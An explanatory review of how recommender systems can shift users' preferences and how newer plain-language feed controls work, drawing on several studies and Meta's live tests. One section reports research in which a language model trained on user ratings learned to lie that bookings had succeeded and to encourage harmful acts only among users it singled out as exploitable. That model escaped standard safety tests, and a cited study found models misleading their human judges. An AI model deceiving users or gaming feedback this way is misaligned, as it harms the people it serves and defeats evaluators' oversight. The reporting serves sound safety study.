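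| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter their development | Often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two versions of a person, that this objective rewards influence over a long enough period whenever the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run. For example, if shifting a user loses 50 clicks at first but then brings in one extra click a day, the total gain exceeds the loss after 50 days.

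Optimizing over a shorter period removes a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences but creates other incentives. A myopic recommender will always choose clickbait, because users lose trust only later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Optimizing for a user's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to hate it. The 2022 penalty has a similar problem because it combines the real-time, initial and natural-shift scores. Combining them may reduce the faults of each, but it doesn't determine whether the system should follow Derek's initial preferences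 or his later ones.

### Whose judgement counts

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin objected to the 2022 method because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they argue that a system can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would help him, but a penalty for moving him away from his initial preferences would count against it.

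People also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, which happens without their permission. They suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would affect the user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone wrongly identified as a fan of 1970s musicals could correct it.

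This seems the right way to handle the mushrooms case, where the person would approve of the change both before and after it. Bob's case is harder because, once converted, he may be glad of the change and sincerely want to want conspiracy theories. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also change meta-preferences and so make its influence look legitimate. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

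Asking beforehand avoids relying on approval that the influence produced. But it gives a person's earlier self a veto that the person may later have good reason to overrule. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her first instruction might be a carefully made commitment that she is now too hungry to respect, or a resolution she has since reconsidered. The assistant can't tell which from the two requests alone. Consent also has to be informed, which requires reliably forecasting how an item will affect someone. The 2022 model had made such forecasts only for simulated people.

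### Language models trained on thumbs-up

Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings have an incentive like that of a long-horizon recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and rated its answers up or down, and training made answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Within a few rounds, the model behaved harmfully, such as by encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it told users that their tickets were booked.

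In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details of their character, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity hardly changed. Similarly, an average like those in the 2022 table could look good while a recommender seriously harmed one user in fifty.

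The obvious remedies only partly worked. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

In most of these cases the model games the feedback rather than changing preferences, since the user who wanted drugs already wanted them. The closest case to preference change is a set of conversations in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead tended to give better ratings afterwards. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic, and all their users were simulated. They cite a concurrent study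 by Wen and colleagues, which used real people and found that models trained on human judgements learned to mislead the judges about factual and coding questions. Those judges were harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, whereas a user may have told it a great deal.

### Do real feeds change people?

Field studies have produced conflicting results on how recommenders affect what people consume. According to the review in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), some found that recommenders broaden what individuals explore while concentrating overall demand on fewer items, and others found that recommenders narrow individual choices.

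Two large experiments on X measured attitudes rather than preferences about what to see. An attitude is how someone feels about or judges a person, group or issue, such as how warmly a Democrat feels towards Republicans. It can change while the person's taste in posts stays the same.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign, without X's help. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of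 these features counted as polarising. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

Users who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and users who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment.

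The experiment found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This matters for the incentive argument because training on engagement rewards a system for making people hostile only if hostile people engage more. The differences in likes and reposts were in that direction, so a larger study might find an effect, but the researchers expect it to be small.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. A combined index of their political opinions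 moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these opinions.

Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility towards the other party. This does not contradict the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who cut one group's exposure to polarising posts by 91%, while X's algorithm only raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17%.

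The data on which accounts people followed come closest to showing a preference shift. Of the users who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' sample, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who left the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it, which may be why leaving changed so little. But the two starting groups had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

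Following someone is a choice about what to see, and it changes the chronological feed as well. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had not. The algorithm also raised engagement, but the experiment cannot show that engagement rose because people's tastes had changed, or that X's system had learned to change their tastes to raise engagement. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then offering both groups the same slates and comparing their choices.

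## 2025 and 2026: users tell the feed what they want in plain language

Pressing "not interested" doesn't reveal the user's reason. A request like "fewer diet videos, but keep the recipes" is much more specific, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can interpret it. Since 2025, researchers and platforms have used these models to turn such requests into changes in the ranking.

### Adding the request to the ranking score

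Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, kept the usual weighted sum of predicted actions and added one term for the user's request r:

score(u,i,r) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i) + w_control v(u,i,r)

Here v(u,i,r) estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the request r. A request can be a passing wish, such as a film for tonight, or a standing rule, such as never recommending war films. The engagement terms stay because people put only a few of their preferences into words, so the system has to infer the rest.

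A language model could estimate v by comparing the request with each item, but a large platform would need billions of comparisons per request. The researchers therefore used distillation, which trains a lightweight model to reproduce the judgements of a more compute-intensive one. One language model wrote requests on behalf of simulated film viewers, and another scored how well films fitted them, which produced 220,000 examples. The researchers then trained models to convert each request and each film into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that multiplying the two lists together approximates the language model's score. The platform can calculate the items' embeddings in advance, so a new request requires only one embedding computation and some multiplication.

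This takes little enough compute that it can affect which items the system retrieves. Other methods use a language model to reorder a small set of posts that the recommender has already picked, which is little help to someone who wants posts the recommender never picks.

Carroll and colleagues tried the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and eight minutes using the same filters plus a box for requests.

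| Measure | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude from the second result that requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest change in either direction. The participants were film enthusiasts, and the researchers recruited some of them through personal connections. The language models' training data probably included information about most of the films, whereas most posts in a social feed are written after the model is trained.

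The study also provides little evidence about how to balance requests against engagement, because the researchers used only one setting, with w_control, the weight on the request ranking, at 0.995. They combined each film's positions in two rankings, one by request and one by engagement, because this worked better than combining the raw scores. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. One participant started with a detailed request and then made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for.

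### Interviewing people about the feed they want

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an articulation gap, in which people want custom feeds but fail to foresee the choices that such a feed depends on. One participant asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. Others asked for funny posts without saying what kind of humour they liked.

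The researchers built an interviewer from a language model, which asks one question at a time in three stages:

- **Purpose:** what a post should do for the user, such as teach them something or calm them down.
- **Relevance:** which topics belong in the feed, including borderline ones. Someone who wants science may love astronomy and hate anything about human biology.
- **Quality:** which tone, framing and emotional effect the user wants. A sports fan might accept only factual updates, or might enjoy some hype.

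After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The language model then writes a detailed specification, which the user can correct. The model filters out irrelevant posts, then scores the rest against the specification.

All 400 participants began by describing a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description using instructions that covered similar topics. Everyone compared the two resulting feeds side by side, using real posts from the social network Bluesky.

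| Second description | Preferred the second feed | Neutral | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The written instructions brought no significant improvement, so people apparently needed specific questions with examples, not just a reminder of what to think about. Interviewed participants also liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, compared with 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%.

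Still, nearly three in ten preferred the feed they had described without help. Some found the interview feed repetitive. A Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts from it, because the extra preferences diluted the one that mattered most. The system had only 10,000 to 20,000 posts to choose from, and a larger supply would probably help.

The interview may also have changed what people wanted. Interviewed participants rated even their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they liked. Participants often echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them in. Popowski and colleagues conclude that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them. This is a milder case of a system shaping the preferences it records. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would have given the same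 answers a week later.

### Meta's Shape Your Feed

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built for its own feeds and tested on live traffic. Users can instruct it by choosing topics or typing preferences on a settings page, by texting or speaking to the Meta AI assistant, or by tapping a button on a post. A language model writes these buttons for each post so that users can object to that post's subject or style.

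The system keeps the results in a text profile of what the user likes and dislikes, and how strongly. The design lets users see and edit it. When a new instruction arrives, a language model merges duplicates, strengthens recurring wishes, removes contradictions and adds related interests. A request for sourdough recipes could therefore add baking in general to the profile without the user mentioning it. The paper doesn't specify which of two contradictory wishes to keep, so Alice's conflicting instructions about unhealthy food would be a problem here too.

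The profile then changes the feed in several steps:

1. When the user names a new interest, the system searches for matching posts in the background and stores the most promising ones.
2. When it assembles the feed, it adds some of these to the posts that the ordinary recommender has picked.
3. A language model scores how well each post fits the profile. Posts that match an interest get positive scores, and posts that match a dislike get negative ones.
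4. The system prunes, or removes, every post whose fit is below a threshold τ, however engaging it is likely to be.
5. It ranks the remaining posts by a blend of fit and predicted engagement:

final score = α × fit + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a user asks for more technology news but no AI hype. In this invented example, α is 0.5 and τ is −0.2.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Fit | Result |
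|---|---|---|---|
| AI will replace everyone by Friday | 0.9 | −0.6 | Removed |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Report on a new chip factory | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Engagement alone would have put the AI post first and the factory report last, but the request moves the report to the top and removes the AI post. How often this happens in practice depends heavily on α and τ, which Xu and colleagues don't publish. If α is small, users may notice little besides the pruning.

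#### Training the scoring model

The scoring model has to be fast, so Meta used a fairly small one, Llama 3 8B. The researchers first trained it to imitate a panel of larger language models that had voted on whether posts fitted users' profiles. They then used direct preference optimisation to refine it on users' own actions, such as pressing "Show Less" or dismissing a post.

This method learns from pairs of answers to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. Unlike ordinary learning from human feedback, it needs no separate reward function. It adjusts the model itself to reduce

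loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the input, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to departures from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen answer, relative to that of the rejected one, is higher under the model than under the copy.

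Suppose a user pressed "Show Less" on a post, so "poor fit" is the chosen answer and "good fit" the rejected one. The frozen copy gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the probability of "poor fit" to 0.8 and lowers that of "good fit" to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.22.

Few users give explicit feedback, so the panel of language models supplied more pairs. From either source, the scoring model learns whether a post fits the profile, but not whether the profile accurately describes what the user wants.

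The finished model was right on 95.8% of 1,029 examples labelled by people. Few of the posts matched a profile, and the other published figures imply that a model that always answered "no match" would have been right about 91% of the time. About a quarter of the matches the finished model accepted were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones.

Meta's existing model predicted almost the same chance that a user would press "Show Less" for posts that matched the user's profile as for posts that didn't. The profile therefore contained wishes that the model had not learned from behaviour.

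#### The live test

Meta ran the test for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. A control group had the ordinary ranking and fixed feedback options such as "spam". Another group had the generated buttons but kept the ordinary ranking, which separates the effect of asking better questions from the effect of acting on the answers.

| Change compared with the ordinary system | Full system | Generated buttons only |
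|---|---|---|
| Interface clicks | +2.90% | +3.30% |
| Posts dismissed | −1.70% | +0.68% (not significant) |
| Posts disliked | −2.74% | −0.13% (not significant) |
| Interest consumption | +0.16% | −0.029% (not significant) |

Interest consumption measures whether users take up and stay with topics that are new to them. The generated buttons received 76% of the taps when they appeared beside fixed ones. People gave more feedback with the generated buttons, but feed quality did not improve until the system used that feedback.

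The gains from the full system are small. For every 1,000 posts that users of the ordinary feed disliked, users of the new one disliked about 973. The effect may have been larger for people who used the buttons, since those who didn't would have seen little change, but Xu and colleagues don't report results for the two groups separately. They also report no survey of whether users felt more satisfied or more in control.

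The live test covered only the generated buttons, so nobody in it used their own words. Meta excluded typed and spoken requests to keep differences between interfaces from affecting the result. A language model wrote the options and interpreted the taps.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few users volunteer any input, whether by typing or tapping, and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking. Older feedback buttons had the same problem. They suggest asking people for preferences when their interests seem to be changing, and applying what the system learns to users who reveal little. The second idea might improve more people's feeds, but the system would be guessing what silent users would have said.

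### The controls that reached users

Meta's products started with lists of topics. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* reports that Instagram opened its list to all American users of Reels, its short-video feed, in December 2025, after a test that began in October. Users could add or remove interests and watch sample videos for each. Social Media Today reports that Instagram extended the feature to its Explore feed in April 2026 and then to its main feed, with an initial list inferred from each user's activity. Threads, Meta's text-based network, had its own launches in February and June.

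The main-feed version arrived in June. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that users could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. This seems at odds with Meta's *User Control*, updated three months earlier, which said the company wanted people "to be in charge of the types of content" they see.

Facebook followed on October 13, 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt where users can state what they like, which immediately changes their main feed and Reels. Facebook also began asking follow-up questions after people press "Interested" or "Not interested", and they can answer in their own words. This resembles the continuing exchange proposed in 2021. It may also reach people who would never open a settings page, because Facebook asks them just after they have expressed an opinion.

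### Topics and values

Most of these requests concern topics, which is the main objection to calling any of this value learning. Instagram's control is a list of topics, and Facebook's lets users add and remove them. Popowski and colleagues found that even when people can write anything, they tend to describe broad subjects and leave out what makes a post worth reading.

A topic can stand in for a value, but the recommender has to infer which one. For example, two people might ask for less politics, one because they are tired of hostility and the other because they find politics dull. The first person would welcome a civil debate about taxes. A topic filter treats both requests alike, so it would hide that debate from the first person and still show them an angry argument about parking. A system that took the reason for the request into account could also handle posts that the request didn't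 mention.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people rank posts by values directly. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and independent thought. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for everything else gets a total of 6 for a user who sets caring to 1, and −6 for a user who sets it to −1.

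The researchers tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 participants answered a questionnaire about their values and then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

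So people can often recognise the values in a feed, though less reliably when it reflects several values, as almost anyone's would. Recognising a feed doesn't mean preferring it, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave open whether people would choose value-ranked feeds over time. They also found almost no correlation between the new order and X's order, and took this as evidence that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But the same would be true of a random shuffle, so the low correlation alone shows only that the feeds were different.

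The scoring also gives 0 for caring both to cruel posts and to posts that have nothing to do with caring. A user who turns caring up will see more kind posts, but the caring score won't rank a cruel post below a weather report. And a post that expresses a value doesn't necessarily help anyone live by it. For example, someone who values nature may be better served by closing the app than by looking at more pictures of forests.

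Jonathan Stray, who led the 2021 proposal, has since helped to build a feed with a control of this kind. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed that Stray and Renée DiResta made for Bluesky, with more than 60,000 daily users. Users move sliders to set where posts come from and how much a post's constructiveness and predicted engagement count. They can therefore see and change the trade-off that most platforms make for them. However, they set it by hand, and the designers chose which qualities get a slider.

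Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that better controls will not be enough without a better way to represent values. Their co-authors include Ivan Vendrov, who worked on the 2021 proposal, and Matija Franklin, who worked on meta-preferences. They object to preference-based methods, including direct preference optimisation, because a preference for A over B does not show why someone holds it. A compulsion, a fad and a deep commitment can all produce the same choice. They also object to storing values as plain text, because the system must then reinterpret vague phrases in each new situation and can mistake suggestions a user merely accepted for the user's own values. Both objections apply to Shape Your Feed, which uses both methods.

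They instead propose "thick models of value", which record how a person's values relate to one another and to the reasons behind their choices. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. The method counts something as a value only if it matters to the person not only as a means to something else. On a feed, a user might ask for cooking videos and explain in the interview that they look for recipes to share with friends. The recommender could then suggest a guide to hosting a dinner and skip a chilli-eating contest between strangers.

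Edelman and colleagues concede that this attractive approach is still mostly theoretical, and they don't test a recommender. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues would exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because people want wealth as a means to other things. But Schwartz's list includes it, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included a slider for it.
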